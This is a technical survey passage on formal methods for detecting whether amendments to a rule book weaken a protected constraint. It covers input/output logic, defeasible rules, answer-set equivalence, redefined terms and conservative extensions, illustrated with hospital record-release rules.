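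Makinson and van der Torre avoid the conflict with constrained output, which uses only the largest subsets of N whose output is consistent with the situation. Chisholm's example has only one such subset, which omits (⊤, h) and yields ¬t, as intended. When there are several, an obligation holds under the skeptical reading only if all of them yield it, and under the credulous reading if at least one does.

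Constrained output isn't a closure operation, so the test with one query per norm doesn't work here. Makinson and van der Torre illustrate the problem with rules for a holiday cottage. One norm forbids having a fence or a dog. The other requires a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog. When there is a dog, the general ban no longer applies, and the owner must put up a fence and a sign.

Now a drafter splits the ban into two norms, "no fence" and "no dog". Each version can be derived from the other, so neither is weaker under the test. With a dog present, "no dog" must be dropped, but "no fence" can be kept if the norm about the fence and the sign is dropped instead. This gives two largest subsets, one yielding "no fence" and the other "a fence and a sign". On the cautious reading, only "no fence, or a sign" remains, so an owner without a fence no longer needs a sign. Makinson and van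 der Torre list this dependence on wording among their doubts about the method, and leave open whether it is "a virtue, or a vice".

The example also shows that adding a norm can remove an obligation. If the cottage rules contain only "no dog" and the norm about the fence and the sign, an owner with a dog must put up both a fence and a sign. Adding "no fence" cancels that obligation on the cautious reading. A checker for constrained output therefore can't treat a revision as harmless just because it only adds norms, and it may have to compare the outputs situation by situation.

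### What a query costs

*On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic* (Sun and Robaldo, 2017) proves that deciding whether x is in out(N, A) is coNP-complete for out1, out2 and out4. The problem is coNP-hard because an empty norm set yields exactly the tautologies, and recognising tautologies is already coNP-complete. It is in coNP because every "no" answer has a short proof. For out1, the proof gives a truth assignment for each norm that doesn't apply, making the facts true and the norm's condition false, and one more that makes all the remaining norms' obligations true and x false.

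For out3, Sun and Robaldo showed only that the problem lies between coNP and P^NP, the class of problems an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. Their algorithm for out3 works this way, calling the solver each time it feeds obligations back in as facts.

*Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi* (Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas, 2023) closed the gap by proving that all four operations are coNP-complete. It showed that whenever an obligation doesn't follow under out3, there is a small countermodel with one "output world", in which people meet all the obligations that apply, and a limited number of "input worlds" that fit the situation.

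*Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi (Extended Abstract)* (2024) gives an example based on European data protection law. The norms require lawful processing of data, erasure of data after unlawful processing, and no erasure after lawful processing. Somebody has processed data unlawfully, and the question is whether these seemingly conflicting norms imply something absurd, such as an obligation to kill the boss. The countermodel for out1 and out2 has an output world with lawful processing, erasure and a living boss, and an input world with unlawful processing. The output world satisfies the two norms that apply, and the ban on erasure doesn't apply because processing is unlawful in the input world, so the absurd obligation doesn't follow. A checker could give reviewers such a countermodel as the reason for a "weaker" verdict.

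Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas also translate each query into a single formula of polynomial size for a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The formula uses only a few copies of each yes-or-no feature for out2 and out4, but slightly more copies than there are norms for out1 and out3. With 50 norms and 30 features, the latter comes to about 1,600 variables, which is small for a modern solver, although some formulas of that size are hard to solve.

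Steen (2025), in *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, solves a broader problem. His program, rio, computes a finite list of obligations from which the entire output follows, so people don't have to guess which obligations to ask about. For out1 this takes one call to a SAT solver per norm. For out3 the number of calls grows at worst with the square of the number of norms, and for out2, out4 and constrained output it can grow exponentially. Reviewers could use these lists to see what a revision changes in a given situation. The comparison test only requires deciding whether one obligation follows, and Steen acknowledges that direct methods do this with less computation.

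Steen reports no running times and leaves a full evaluation to later work, partly because few benchmark problems exist. But he tries rio on a real dispute, using nine norms. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the European Central Bank's bond purchases. Without constraints, out3 produces a contradiction. With constraints, the cautious reading yields only that the German court must follow the ruling if it is methodically sound. Ranking one court's norms above the other's resolves the dispute in that court's favour.

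The algorithm that a checker uses also needs to be checked. *Goal-Directed Decision Procedures for Input/Output Logics* (Steen, 2021) presents a method for out2 as complete, but the method misses some obligations. For example, if contractors' requests require a log entry and outsiders' requests require a call to the patient, then a request from "a contractor or an outsider" requires one or the other. The method misses this combined obligation because it considers the two original obligations separately. In a comparison, this error would cause a false alarm but wouldn't let a weakening through. The 2025 method handles such cases correctly.

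Constrained output is computationally harder. Sun and Robaldo proved that deciding whether an obligation survives on the cautious reading is complete for coNP^NP. This class is like coNP, except that verifying a short proof may require calls to an NP solver. The problem is this hard because a checker may have to search through subsets of norms and solve a hard problem for each subset.

The complexity of checking entailment in SDL depends on whether obligations can occur inside other obligations, as in "it ought to be the case that clerks are obliged to refuse". With nesting, entailment is PSPACE-complete. Without it, entailment is coNP-complete, because a counterexample needs at most one ideal world for each obligation that has to fail, or one if none has to. Sun and Robaldo cite a 1995 result by Joseph Halpern showing the same drop in complexity for two closely related logics. The hospital's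 rules for clerks can be written in SDL without nesting, but a clause that forbids the hospital to permit something needs it, because the clause is a norm about norms.

### What permissions add

The tests above compare only obligations and prohibitions. People may also want to protect a permission, such as a patient's freedom to read her own records. Makinson and van der Torre distinguish weak (or negative) permission, which exists whenever the norms don't prohibit something, from explicit (or positive) permission, which comes from a norm that grants it.

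Adding obligations can remove weak permissions, which exist only where no rule forbids an action. Suppose no rule stops patients from reading their own records, and the hospital adds "patients may not read their records during an investigation". The new norm set still forbids everything the old one did, so it passes every test for obligations, but patients have lost the permission to read their records during an investigation. A checker that protects a weak permission therefore has to look for added prohibitions rather than removed ones.

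The checker also has to test narrower situations. If it queries only the case of a patient who asks for her record, it finds no prohibition, because those facts don't imply an investigation. The prohibition appears only when the query includes the investigation. Obligations don't have this problem under out1 to out4, because an obligation that holds in a general situation also holds in every narrower one.

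Explicit permissions raise the question of what follows from them. Sun and Robaldo use an example from Makinson and van der Torre in which anyone with a salary must pay tax and anyone over 18 may vote. Does a person with a salary have permission to vote? There are two answers:

- On the "static" reading, no. Having a salary doesn't imply being over 18, so the permission isn't derivable. This reading combines the obligations with one stated permission at a time.
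- On the "dynamic" reading, yes. If the law forbade people with salaries to vote, it would both permit and forbid voting for a person of 30 with a salary. The existing permission therefore stands in the way of such a ban.

For most of the operations, Sun and Robaldo show that checking a weak permission in one situation is NP-complete and checking a static permission is coNP-complete. Checking a dynamic permission is harder for all four operations, because it requires finding a situation where a conflict would arise and then confirming the conflict. This check is complete for NP^NP, the counterpart of coNP^NP in which "yes" rather than "no" answers have short proofs.

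Suppose a revision deletes only the permission to vote. The obligations stay the same, so the two norm sets are equivalent when compared by obligations. But a later ban on voting by people with salaries would no longer conflict with anything, and it would also pass the check because it only adds a prohibition. To protect the right to vote, the checker would have to test the explicit permission separately and check each new prohibition against it. Comparing obligations alone can also miss the weakening of a prohibition if the revision adds a permission that overrides it.

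## Added exceptions, narrower scope and changed deadlines

Most amendments change only part of a rule, by adding an exception, moving a date or limiting the rule to fewer people. Knowing which part changed, and in which direction, is often enough to tell whether the rule could have become weaker, without having to check every case.

### Condition, target and deadline

Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, divide a prohibition into three parts. The condition switches the prohibition on, the target is what it forbids, and the deadline switches it off. In their example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a highway may not go faster than 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh. They write this norm as

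(km2 ∧ car, sp70, km7)

where ∧ means "and", km2 means that the vehicle has reached kilometre 2, and sp70 means that its speed is above 70 km/h. Once km2 is true, it stays true for the rest of the journey.

A trace is a sequence of states s₁, ..., sₘ, in this case one vehicle's journey. It violates a prohibition (C, P, D) if there are positions i ≤ j such that:

- C is true at sᵢ;
- P is true at sⱼ;
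- D is false at every state from sᵢ to sⱼ, including both ends.

The positions i and j can be the same, so a car that enters kilometre 2 at 90 km/h violates the norm at once.

One formula is more specific than another if it is true in fewer states. A car that drives at 60 km/h except in kilometre 3, where it reaches 75, violates the norm above. The table shows six ways to change the norm and how this car fares under each.

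| Part changed | New version | Effect on the norm | The car that did 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition, more specific | applies from km 4 | weaker | complies |
| Condition, less specific | applies from km 1 | stronger | violates |
| Target, more specific | limit of 80 km/h | weaker | complies |
| Target, less specific | limit of 60 km/h | stronger | violates |
| Deadline, less specific | ends at km 3 | weaker | complies |
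| Deadline, more specific | ends at km 9 | stronger | violates |

The same journey is a counterexample to all three weakenings. The deadline km3 is true on more of the road than km7, so it is less specific and ends the prohibition sooner, although the deadline rows may look reversed.

A small change to a deadline can abolish a norm. In one example of weakening, Dell'Anna and colleagues change the norm (a, c, e) to (a, c, e or a). The new deadline includes the norm's own condition, so the prohibition expires in the same state that activates it, and no trace can violate it. On the highway, this would be a limit that starts at kilometre 2 and lasts "until kilometre 7 or kilometre 2, whichever comes first".

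A more specific condition doesn't always weaken a norm. Suppose the highway norm applied only to "a car past kilometre 2 that is going faster than 70". Fewer cars would meet the condition, but every car that broke the old norm would still break the new one. A checker that flags any part changed in the weakening direction is therefore sound for a single norm, but not complete.

A program that writes revisions can also avoid weakenings by using only edits that can't weaken a norm. DDNR, built by Dell'Anna and colleagues, revises norms to fit recorded journeys that an outside evaluator has labelled good or bad. Its operator chooses whether it proposes weakenings, strengthenings or any alteration. To strengthen a norm, it adds alternatives to the condition or the target with "or", and adds requirements to the deadline with "and". These edits can't remove a violation from any journey, recorded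 or not, so someone guarding a constraint could restrict the program to strengthenings and skip the comparison. If the operator allows any alteration, the program may weaken the norm whenever that fits the data better.

### When an earlier deadline makes a norm stricter

In their 2018 paper, Dell'Anna and colleagues wrote that a less strict deadline relaxes a norm, whether the norm is an obligation or a prohibition. This is right for the highway prohibition but can fail for an obligation. Suppose cars entering kilometre 2 must pay a toll before kilometre 7, and an amendment moves the deadline to kilometre 5. A driver who pays at kilometre 6 complies with the old norm but violates the new one, so the earlier deadline has made the norm stricter.

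Paying the toll is a duty to achieve something by a certain point. Other obligations are duties to maintain something until a certain point. For example, "keep your speed at 70 or below until kilometre 7" restates the highway prohibition as a duty to maintain. The speed obligation in the 2018 paper is also of this kind, since cars must stay below 50 km/h until they leave the road. The deadline rule works for that obligation.

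The paper doesn't separate the two. In its model, a norm ends as soon as someone obeys it, someone violates it or the deadline arrives. For the formal definition of a violation, it refers to an earlier publication. Ending the norm on obedience makes sense for the toll, because a driver who has paid owes nothing more. The same rule, applied literally to a speed limit, would release a driver who had stayed below 50 for a moment.

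| Kind of norm | Narrower condition | Target true in more states | Earlier deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | weaker | stronger | weaker |
| Duty to maintain | weaker | weaker | weaker |
| Duty to achieve | weaker | weaker | stronger |

Suppose the hospital must keep a log of each release for ten years and must tell the patient about it within ten days. An amendment replaces "ten" with "five" in both rules. The same edit weakens the duty to keep the log and strengthens the duty to tell the patient. A checker therefore has to identify the kind of norm before it can judge a changed time limit.

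### Changes in opposite directions

Suppose the highway authority raises the limit to 80 km/h but extends it to kilometre 9. The car that did 75 in kilometre 3 violates only the old norm, while a car that does 85 in kilometre 8 violates only the new one. The two norms are incomparable, so the revision weakens the old norm, no matter how much the extra two kilometres improve safety.

Opposite changes to a norm's condition and target can also cancel out. A drafter might rewrite the norm as "no vehicle that has entered the highway may be a car past kilometre 2 going faster than 70, until kilometre 7". The condition is now less specific because it covers every vehicle from kilometre 1, while the target is more specific because it mentions cars and kilometre 2. The same journeys violate both versions, since the drafter has only moved part of the condition into the target.

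Directions alone therefore don't settle such cases, and the checker must look for a trace that violates the old norm but not the new one. If any state can follow any other, it only has to consider traces of up to three states:

1. a state that switches the old prohibition on;
2. if needed, a state in which the new deadline has arrived but the old one hasn't;
3. a state in which the old target is true.

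The checker can shorten any longer counterexample to this form. States before the first or after the last contribute nothing to the violation of the old rule, and removing them can't create a violation of the new one. Among the states in between, only one that ends the new prohibition in time may matter. The search is therefore small enough to write as a single formula for a SAT solver. The solver may find a counterexample that no real car could produce, such as a jump from kilometre 2 to kilometre 6. A model of the road would remove these false alarms but make the traces longer.

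Revisions that change several norms raise the same difficulty. Dell'Anna and colleagues note that when a revision relaxes some norms and strengthens others, we can compare the old and new sets only by the behaviour they allow.

### An exception as a narrower condition

Adding "except for billing records" to the hospital's rule narrows its condition. The rule used to forbid release on requests 6, 8, 10 and 12. With the exception, it forbids release only on 6 and 10, so 8 and 12 are now allowed.

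An exception to a norm (a, x) for cases of type f turns it into (a and not f, x). Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Change*, a survey of formal work on amending rules, describe this as an operation called refinement. It has two steps:

1. Split the norm into two halves, (a and f, x) and (a and not f, x).
2. Delete the original norm and the first half, and keep the second.

In the hospital example, the two halves of the original norm are a ban for billing records and a ban for medical records, and the exception deletes the billing half. Adding an exception is therefore a partial deletion, even though it makes the rule's text longer. The definition requires a logic that allows reasoning by cases, because otherwise the two halves together wouldn't imply the original norm.

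Some exceptions are harmless. Adding "except where the patient has consented in writing" changes nothing, because the rule never forbade release with consent. An exception for billing records would also be harmless if another rule already banned their release without consent.

### Rules that defeat other rules

In some rule systems, such as defeasible logic, one rule can override another without anyone editing the overridden rule. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) describes three types of rule in this logic. Strict rules always hold, defeasible rules hold unless there is contrary evidence, and defeaters only block the conclusions of other rules. When two applicable rules conflict, a priority relation determines which prevails.

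According to *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012), defeaters can prevent a conclusion but can't support one. A defeater for billing records would therefore stop the ban on releasing them from applying. The clerk could then release a bill without breaking a rule, even though the defeater wouldn't grant permission to do so.

The hospital could build up its rules like this, with each new rule overriding the ones before it:

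| Rules in force | Release forbidden on |
|---|---|
| Protected rule alone | 6, 8, 10, 12 |
| Protected rule, plus "the ban does not apply to billing records" | 6, 10 |
| Both of these, plus "billing records may not go to outsiders without consent" | 6, 10, 12 |

Each step only adds a rule. The first addition weakens the protection, and the second restores part of it. Deleting the third rule would weaken the protection again.

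Under the operations out1 to out4, adding norms never removes an obligation, so a revision that only adds norms can't weaken a constraint. When rules can defeat each other, a revision can weaken a constraint without deleting any rules.

The philosopher John Horty illustrates the same point with table manners. His three rules are not to eat with your fingers, to put your napkin on your lap, and, if you are served asparagus, to eat it with your fingers. When asparagus is served, the ban on fingers no longer applies, but the napkin rule still does. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) takes this as an example of how general obligations should extend to more specific situations unless something there conflicts with them. This requires a nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion.

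An exception also differs from a rule about what to do after a violation, because only the exception narrows what counts as a violation. If a rule against eating with the fingers exempts asparagus, a guest who eats asparagus that way hasn't done anything wrong. But a clerk who has to tell a patient about an improper release is making up for a breach.

A drafter can introduce the same exception in several ways. Maranhão and colleagues distinguish three approaches, which for the hospital would look like this:

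- Rewrite the ban so that it covers only medical records.
- Keep the ban and add a rule that makes it inapplicable to billing records.
- Keep the ban, add a permission to release billing records, and rank the permission above the ban.

All three allow release on requests 8 and 12, but only the first changes the text of the ban. With the third, the hospital could have both rules in place for years and then weaken the ban just by changing their ranking. The checker must therefore compare the ranking too.

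The Argentine legal philosopher Carlos Alchourrón criticised defeasible logics for hiding such changes. He thought that when a conclusion no longer holds, the change to its premises should be visible. His objection is especially strong for a protected constraint, because reviewers will notice an exception more easily if it has to appear in the constraint itself. But a rule with many exceptions, some with exceptions of their own, soon becomes hard to read.

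### Which rule prevails

Lawyers traditionally resolve conflicts between rules using three principles, as Maranhão and colleagues explain. A rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority (*lex superior*), a later rule over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a more specific rule over a more general one (*lex specialis*). *Lex superior* outranks the other two, which can conflict with each other.

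In the survey's example of such a conflict, a new statute lets companies that run federal roads use the roadsides commercially, while an older rule lets electricity companies use roadsides for their power lines. If the road companies want to charge for the space, the new statute prevails if the later rule takes priority, but the electricity rule arguably prevails if the more specific one does. Even this is open to dispute, because the new statute is more specific about roads. When a protected constraint is in a conflict like this, a checker should test each plausible ranking of the rules and pass the revision only if the constraint survives all of them.

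When later rules override earlier ones, their order matters. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), a woman named Karli first says that her health conditions must be shared with her children, and later says not to share her medical records. The second statement forbids sharing anything from her records, even with her children. Had she made the statements in the opposite order, the duty to inform her children would have been an exception to the ban. A clerk who filed the two statements in the opposite order could therefore weaken the prohibition while leaving their wording intact.

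The simplest protection is to rank the constraint above all other rules, as a constitution does with its own provisions. A lower-ranked rule then can't override it by being later or more specific. Some access-control software similarly lets prohibitions override permissions.

### Derogation and irrevocable norms

Lawyers call the removal of a rule from a body of law derogation. In explicit derogation, a new provision names the rule it removes. In implicit derogation, a new provision contradicts the existing rules, and something has to go. A household with two rules shows why this can be difficult:

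1. The children spend the hour after dinner on their homework.
2. The children do not watch television while they do their homework.

Together, these rules imply that the children may not watch television in the hour after dinner, though neither rule implies this alone. One evening the parents announce that the children may watch television in that hour. This conflicts with the implied ban, but there is no written ban to delete. The parents could drop rule 1, which would let the children watch television instead of doing their homework, or rule 2, which would let them do their homework in front of the television. Dropping both rules would also resolve the conflict, but it would remove more than necessary.

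In *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) studied how ranking the regulations in a code can settle such choices. If the parents care more about homework than about how the children do it, they drop rule 2. Alchourrón and Makinson's work on derogation led to AGM, a general theory of how to revise a set of beliefs. They developed it with the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, and it is named after the three authors' initials.

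Maranhão and colleagues describe a method from this tradition for removing an implied norm. It finds every minimal group of rules that implies the norm, then removes at least one rule from each group. The household has only one such group, rules 1 and 2. If the parents had also written "no television in the hour after dinner" as rule 3, that rule would form a second group by itself. Deleting only rule 3 would then leave the norm in place, because rules 1 and 2 would still imply it.

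An irrevocable norm is one that derogation may not remove. If rule 2 is irrevocable, the parents can permit television only by dropping rule 1. If both rules are irrevocable, the implied ban is too, even though nobody listed it, and the parents can't consistently adopt the new permission. Conversely, if the parents protect the implied ban, they can't drop rule 1 or rule 2 unless something else takes its place.

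*Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (Coniglio, Figallo and Testa, 2024) discusses a formal version of irrevocability for beliefs. When a belief set contains both a statement α and its protective marker ∘α, nobody can retract α without first removing the marker.

Forbidding a rule's removal doesn't fully protect it when other rules can defeat it. The parents could keep an irrevocable rule 2 in the rule book and add "rule 2 does not apply on Fridays". Maranhão and colleagues distinguish a rule's validity (whether it belongs to the system) from its efficacy (whether it has any effect). On Fridays, rule 2 would still be valid but would have no effect. A clause that protects a constraint should therefore forbid its removal and rank it above any rule that might defeat it.

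### Dormant exceptions

Some exceptions don't apply to any present case but will apply once the facts change. Suppose the hospital adds "except in a declared emergency" to its rule, although its request form doesn't record emergencies. The old and new rules forbid the same releases on all 12 possible requests. If the hospital later adds an emergency box to the form, there are 24 possible requests, and the old rule forbids release on eight of them but the new rule on only four. A check against the original 12 requests would have missed the exception, even though it was already in the amended rule.

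Logic programming has a precise test for this. A logic program consists of rules such as

forbidden ← not staff, not consent, not emergency

which means "release is forbidden if nothing shows that the recipient is staff, that the patient has consented or that there is an emergency". The conclusions that a program supports form an answer set, and some programs have several answer sets or none. Designers can write norms in this form. *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (2011) presents a tool that takes norms written as such a program, together with test scenarios that turn out wrong, and suggests how to revise the norms.

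Two programs are equivalent in the ordinary sense if they have the same answer sets. They are uniformly equivalent if they still have the same answer sets no matter which set of facts someone adds to both. Without an emergency, the hospital's old and new rules are equivalent in the ordinary sense. They aren't uniformly equivalent, because adding the fact "emergency" removes the prohibition from the new program only.

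Eiter, Fink and Woltran (2005), in *Semantical Characterizations and Complexity of Equivalences in Answer Set Programming*, also define a version that allows only facts from a chosen list. If "emergency" isn't on the list, the hospital's two programs count as equivalent. A safe default is therefore to list every fact that either rule set mentions, even if it describes no present case. It also matters who can make the fact true, because if the clerk can tick the emergency box herself, she can apply the exception to any request.

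### Rule sets that agree under every later addition

Future amendments will add rules as well as facts. Two programs are strongly equivalent if adding any set of rules to both leaves them with the same answer sets. *Characterising equilibrium logic and nested logic programs* (2009) notes that strong equivalence implies uniform equivalence, which implies ordinary equivalence.

An example from Eiter and colleagues shows that strong equivalence demands more than uniform equivalence. Adapted to the hospital, it compares two clumsy ways to require a log entry for every request:

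- Old rules: log a request if it isn't flagged, and log it if it is flagged.
- New rules: log a request if it isn't urgent, and log it if it is urgent.

Whatever facts the clerk adds, both versions require her to log every request, so they are uniformly equivalent. Suppose the hospital then adds the rule "every logged request counts as urgent". Under the old rules, every request is logged and therefore urgent, but the new rules have no answer set. The clerk can't log a request on the ground that it isn't urgent, because logging makes it urgent. She also can't log it on the ground that it is urgent, because it would be urgent only if she had logged it, and answer sets don't allow such circular support.

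Strong equivalence is the right comparison when a revision is only meant to tidy up rules that can be defeated. If the old and new versions are strongly equivalent, the hospital can replace one with the other without examining the rest of its rule book or predicting future amendments. This stricter test is unnecessary for out1 to out4, because two norm sets with the same consequences keep the same consequences after any addition. Eiter and colleagues show that uniform and strong equivalence coincide for programs without "not", so testing uniform equivalence is enough for those programs.

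However, strong equivalence is too strict as a test for weakening, because it rejects any revision that adds a new prohibition. A failed test should therefore lead to a closer look rather than a verdict of "weaker". The hospital may also not need strong equivalence if every later rule goes through the checker, which would then detect the loss of the logging duty when someone proposed the rule about urgency. Uniform equivalence would cover changes to the facts, which usually happen without review. The disadvantage is that the checker might block a harmless amendment because of a flaw in an earlier one.

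Strong equivalence is also easier to check in general, even though it covers more possible additions. Deciding it is coNP-complete, while deciding uniform equivalence is complete for Π₂ᵖ, also written coNP^NP. A counterexample to strong equivalence is a pair of sets of statements (X, Y), with X inside Y, that passes a quick test for one program and fails it for the other. For uniform equivalence, X must also be either equal to Y or as large as possible without being equal to it. This makes uniform equivalence harder to check, because confirming that no larger X would do can require another search.

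This difference disappears for many practical rule books. *Dual-normal Logic Programs* (2015) reports that uniform equivalence is also only coNP-complete if at least one of the programs is normal, meaning that none of its rules concludes "A or B". The hospital's rules are of this type. Strong equivalence is known to be decidable in polynomial time when both programs are Horn, meaning that they are normal and don't use "not". But Horn programs can't express exceptions of the form "unless something shows otherwise", which are the rules that made the stricter comparison necessary.

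## Weakening a rule by redefining its terms

Redefining one word in a rule can allow as many previously forbidden cases as adding an exception. For example, the hospital's protected rule originally forbade release on four requests. If the hospital counts contractors as staff, the rule keeps its wording but no longer forbids release on two of them, requests 6 and 8.

### Constitutive rules

"Contractors count as staff" is a constitutive rule. Such rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C", which *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) credits to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. The philosopher John Searle used them to explain how people build institutional facts from brute facts. For example, in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on agents that follow norms, leaving a store with an item without paying for it counts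 as stealing it.

*Legal Requirements Analysis* (2023) points out that a constitutive rule, like any definition, imposes no duties by itself. But *Governing Governance* (2017) notes that legal systems consist largely of rules that define concepts, and that drafters use these rules to keep the norms short. A checker that read only the norms would therefore skip most of the text.

Widening the scope of a definition can also weaken a rule. The definition "In payroll matters, contractors count as staff" has no effect on the release of records. If a drafter deletes "in payroll matters", contractors count as staff everywhere, including in the release rule, which becomes weaker.

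"Employees count as staff" also leaves open whether anyone else does. From that sentence alone, nobody can derive that contractors aren't staff, or therefore that request 6 is forbidden. The hospital can settle this by writing "staff are the employees and nobody else", or by treating its list of counts-as rules as complete. If it treats the list as complete, a revision can weaken the ban just by adding a line.

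Courts change definitions as well. *A Logical Understanding of Legal Interpretation* (Boella, Governatori and colleagues, 2010) models a judge who can't alter norms but can revise the constitutive rules behind them, within the limits set by each norm's purpose. In its example, Mary rides her bike in a park where the law bans vehicles. Suppose bikes count as vehicles and the ban is meant to reduce pollution. The judge could argue that keeping bikes out would make people drive around the park, and rule that bikes in parks aren't vehicles. If bikes didn't count as vehicles and the ban were meant to protect pedestrians, the judge could rule that they do count. Neither ruling changes the ban's wording, but the first narrows "vehicle" and so shrinks the ban's violation set, while the second enlarges both.

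### The polarity of a term

"Staff" works the other way round from "vehicle", since widening it shrinks the violation set. To find the direction for any term, write out the condition under which a release breaks the rule:

record(item) ∧ ¬staff(recipient) ∧ ¬consent(patient)

A term occurs positively if it is within the scope of an even number of negations, including none, and negatively if the number is odd. Widening a positive term can add violations but not remove them, and the reverse is true of a negative term.

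| Term | Occurs | Widening it | Narrowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| record | positively | can only strengthen the rule | can weaken it |
| staff | negatively | can weaken it | can only strengthen the rule |
| consent | negatively | can weaken it | can only strengthen the rule |

The hospital would therefore weaken its rule by treating a patient's silence as consent, or by deciding that laboratory notes aren't records.

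Negations add up through chains of definitions. Suppose staff are "employees who are not suspended". "Suspended" is then under two negations in the violation condition, one from the definition of staff and one from the rule, so it occurs positively. If the hospital decides that suspensions lapse after a week, fewer people count as suspended, more count as staff, and the rule is weaker. Ordinary words such as "unless" and "if" can also hide negations. For example, "if A then B" means "not A, or B".

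The method is quick because the checker doesn't have to go through any cases. It is sound for a single rule, provided the checker knows that the new definition is wider or narrower than the old one. It isn't complete, because if the hospital counts volunteers as staff, the method raises an alarm even when another rule forbids giving records to volunteers.

Redefining a term can weaken one rule and strengthen another. Suppose the hospital also protects the rule "staff may not take records home". Widening "staff" weakens the release rule and strengthens this one, while narrowing it does the reverse. If both rules are protected, any change in who counts as staff needs a closer look. The hospital could avoid this by using two separately defined terms, such as "authorised recipients" in one rule and "people who handle records" in the other.

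A term can occur both negated and unnegated in one rule. "Staff may not send a record to anyone who isn't staff" has the violation condition staff(sender) ∧ ¬staff(recipient). Once contractors count as staff, the rule no longer stops a nurse from sending them records, but it now stops contractors from sending records to outsiders. The old and new versions are incomparable, and the redefinition weakens the rule because it allows something the old version forbade.

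### Substituting the definitions

Polarity doesn't help when the new definition is neither wider nor narrower than the old one. Suppose "staff" used to mean people the hospital employs and now means people who hold a hospital badge. Some employees have no badge, and some contractors have one. The checker then has to compare what the two versions mean:

1. In the old rule, replace each defined term with its old definition, and repeat until only basic terms remain.
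2. Do the same with the new rules and the new definitions.
3. Compare the two results as if nobody had ever defined anything.

In the badge example, the old violation condition is "not employed and no consent", and the new one is "no badge and no consent". A contractor's request for a record, made with a badge but without the patient's consent, meets only the old condition, so it is a counterexample.

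Substitution can make rules very long. If each of 20 definitions uses the previous one twice, writing everything out takes more than a million copies of the first. A checker can avoid this by leaving the definitions in place and giving the two versions of each term different names, such as staff-old and staff-new. It then uses a solver to look for a case that satisfies all the definitions and violates the old rule but not the new ones. When the terms are yes-or-no features, this is no harder than comparing rules without definitions.

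### Consequences in a chosen vocabulary

Substitution requires a full definition of every term, but many rule books state only some of the conditions a term must meet. For example, a hospital's rules may require a doctor and a lawyer to approve every release, and say that nobody may act as both, without defining "doctor" or "lawyer".

The general form of the question is whether the revised rules keep every consequence that the protected constraint had in a chosen vocabulary. Let T_old be the constraint with its definitions, and T_new the whole revised rule book with its own. Both are theories, here sets of statements that are true whenever everybody complies. Let Σ be the vocabulary. The revision passes if, for every statement ψ that uses only words from Σ (apart from logical ones like "and"),

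if T_old entails ψ, then T_new entails ψ.

Schneider calls this relation Σ-entailment in the lecture slides *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Ontology Languages*. T_new must Σ-entail T_old, but the reverse isn't required. In *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*, Jung and Knorr (2025) define the "logical difference" from one theory to another as the set of consequences in Σ that the first has and the second lacks. The checker finds weakenings by computing the difference from old to new. The difference from new to old lists what the revision adds, such as new prohibitions.

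The test's result can depend on which terms Σ contains. When the hospital counts contractors as staff, "a release to a contractor requires consent" is no longer a consequence of the rule. The test detects this loss if Σ contains "contractor", "release" and "consent". If Σ contains "staff" but not "contractor", the test detects no weakening, because "a release to anyone who isn't staff requires consent" still holds. If Σ contains both "staff" and the names of the groups, the test also flags harmless changes. For example, the rule becomes stricter when trainees stop counting as staff, but the test flags the change because "trainees are staff" is no longer a consequence. Σ should therefore contain the basic terms that describe the cases, but not the defined terms.

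Most research on this question concerns a special case, the conservative extension. A theory T₁ ∪ T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ if adding T₂ creates no new consequences in T₁'s vocabulary, or in a chosen smaller vocabulary. For a protected constraint, this is a test for deletions. If the rule book is T₁ ∪ T₂, deleting T₂ loses no consequences in that vocabulary exactly when T₁ ∪ T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁.

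### What the comparison costs in ALC

Logicians have studied conservative extensions mainly in description logics, which are languages for defining classes of things and the relations between them. ALC is the basic one that has all the usual logical operations. It has concept names for classes, such as Release, and role names for relations, such as recipient. From two concepts C and D and a role r, one can build:

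- ¬C (not C), C ⊓ D (both) and C ⊔ D (at least one of the two);
- ∃r.C, for things with at least one r that is a C;
- ∀r.C, for things whose r's are all C's.

A theory in ALC is a finite set of statements C ⊑ D, each meaning that every C is a D. The hospital's rule becomes

Release ⊓ ∃recipient.¬Staff ⊑ Consented

which means that every release with a recipient who isn't staff has the patient's consent.

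Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter proved in *Did I Damage my Ontology?* (2006) that deciding conservative extensions in ALC is 2EXPTIME-complete, whereas ordinary entailment in ALC takes only exponential time. The added difficulty comes from helper terms, which T₂ introduces or which lie outside the chosen vocabulary. If T₂ uses only names that T₁ already has, and the vocabulary covers all of them, the question reduces to ordinary entailment.

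Their algorithm looks for something that T₁ allows and T₁ ∪ T₂ rules out. If somebody wants to delete T₂, this is a counterexample, since the old rules excluded it and the remaining ones don't. The search works roughly as follows:

1. Describe a single individual by the concepts from T₁ that apply to it.
2. For each description that T₁ allows, record every way in which the concepts from T₂ could also apply without contradicting either theory.
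3. If there is no such way, the description is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, build larger descriptions by relating individuals to others already described, and repeat.
5. Stop when this produces no new combination of a description and its recorded ways.

The number of combinations is finite, so the search always ends.

The counterexample may be far too long to read. Ghilardi and colleagues proved that the shortest one can be triply exponential in the size of the theories, but no longer. They built a family of examples in which the size of the theories grows roughly with n². For n = 3, the length of the shortest counterexample is already a number with at least 617 digits. A checker for such theories may therefore detect a weakening without being able to show anyone a counterexample.

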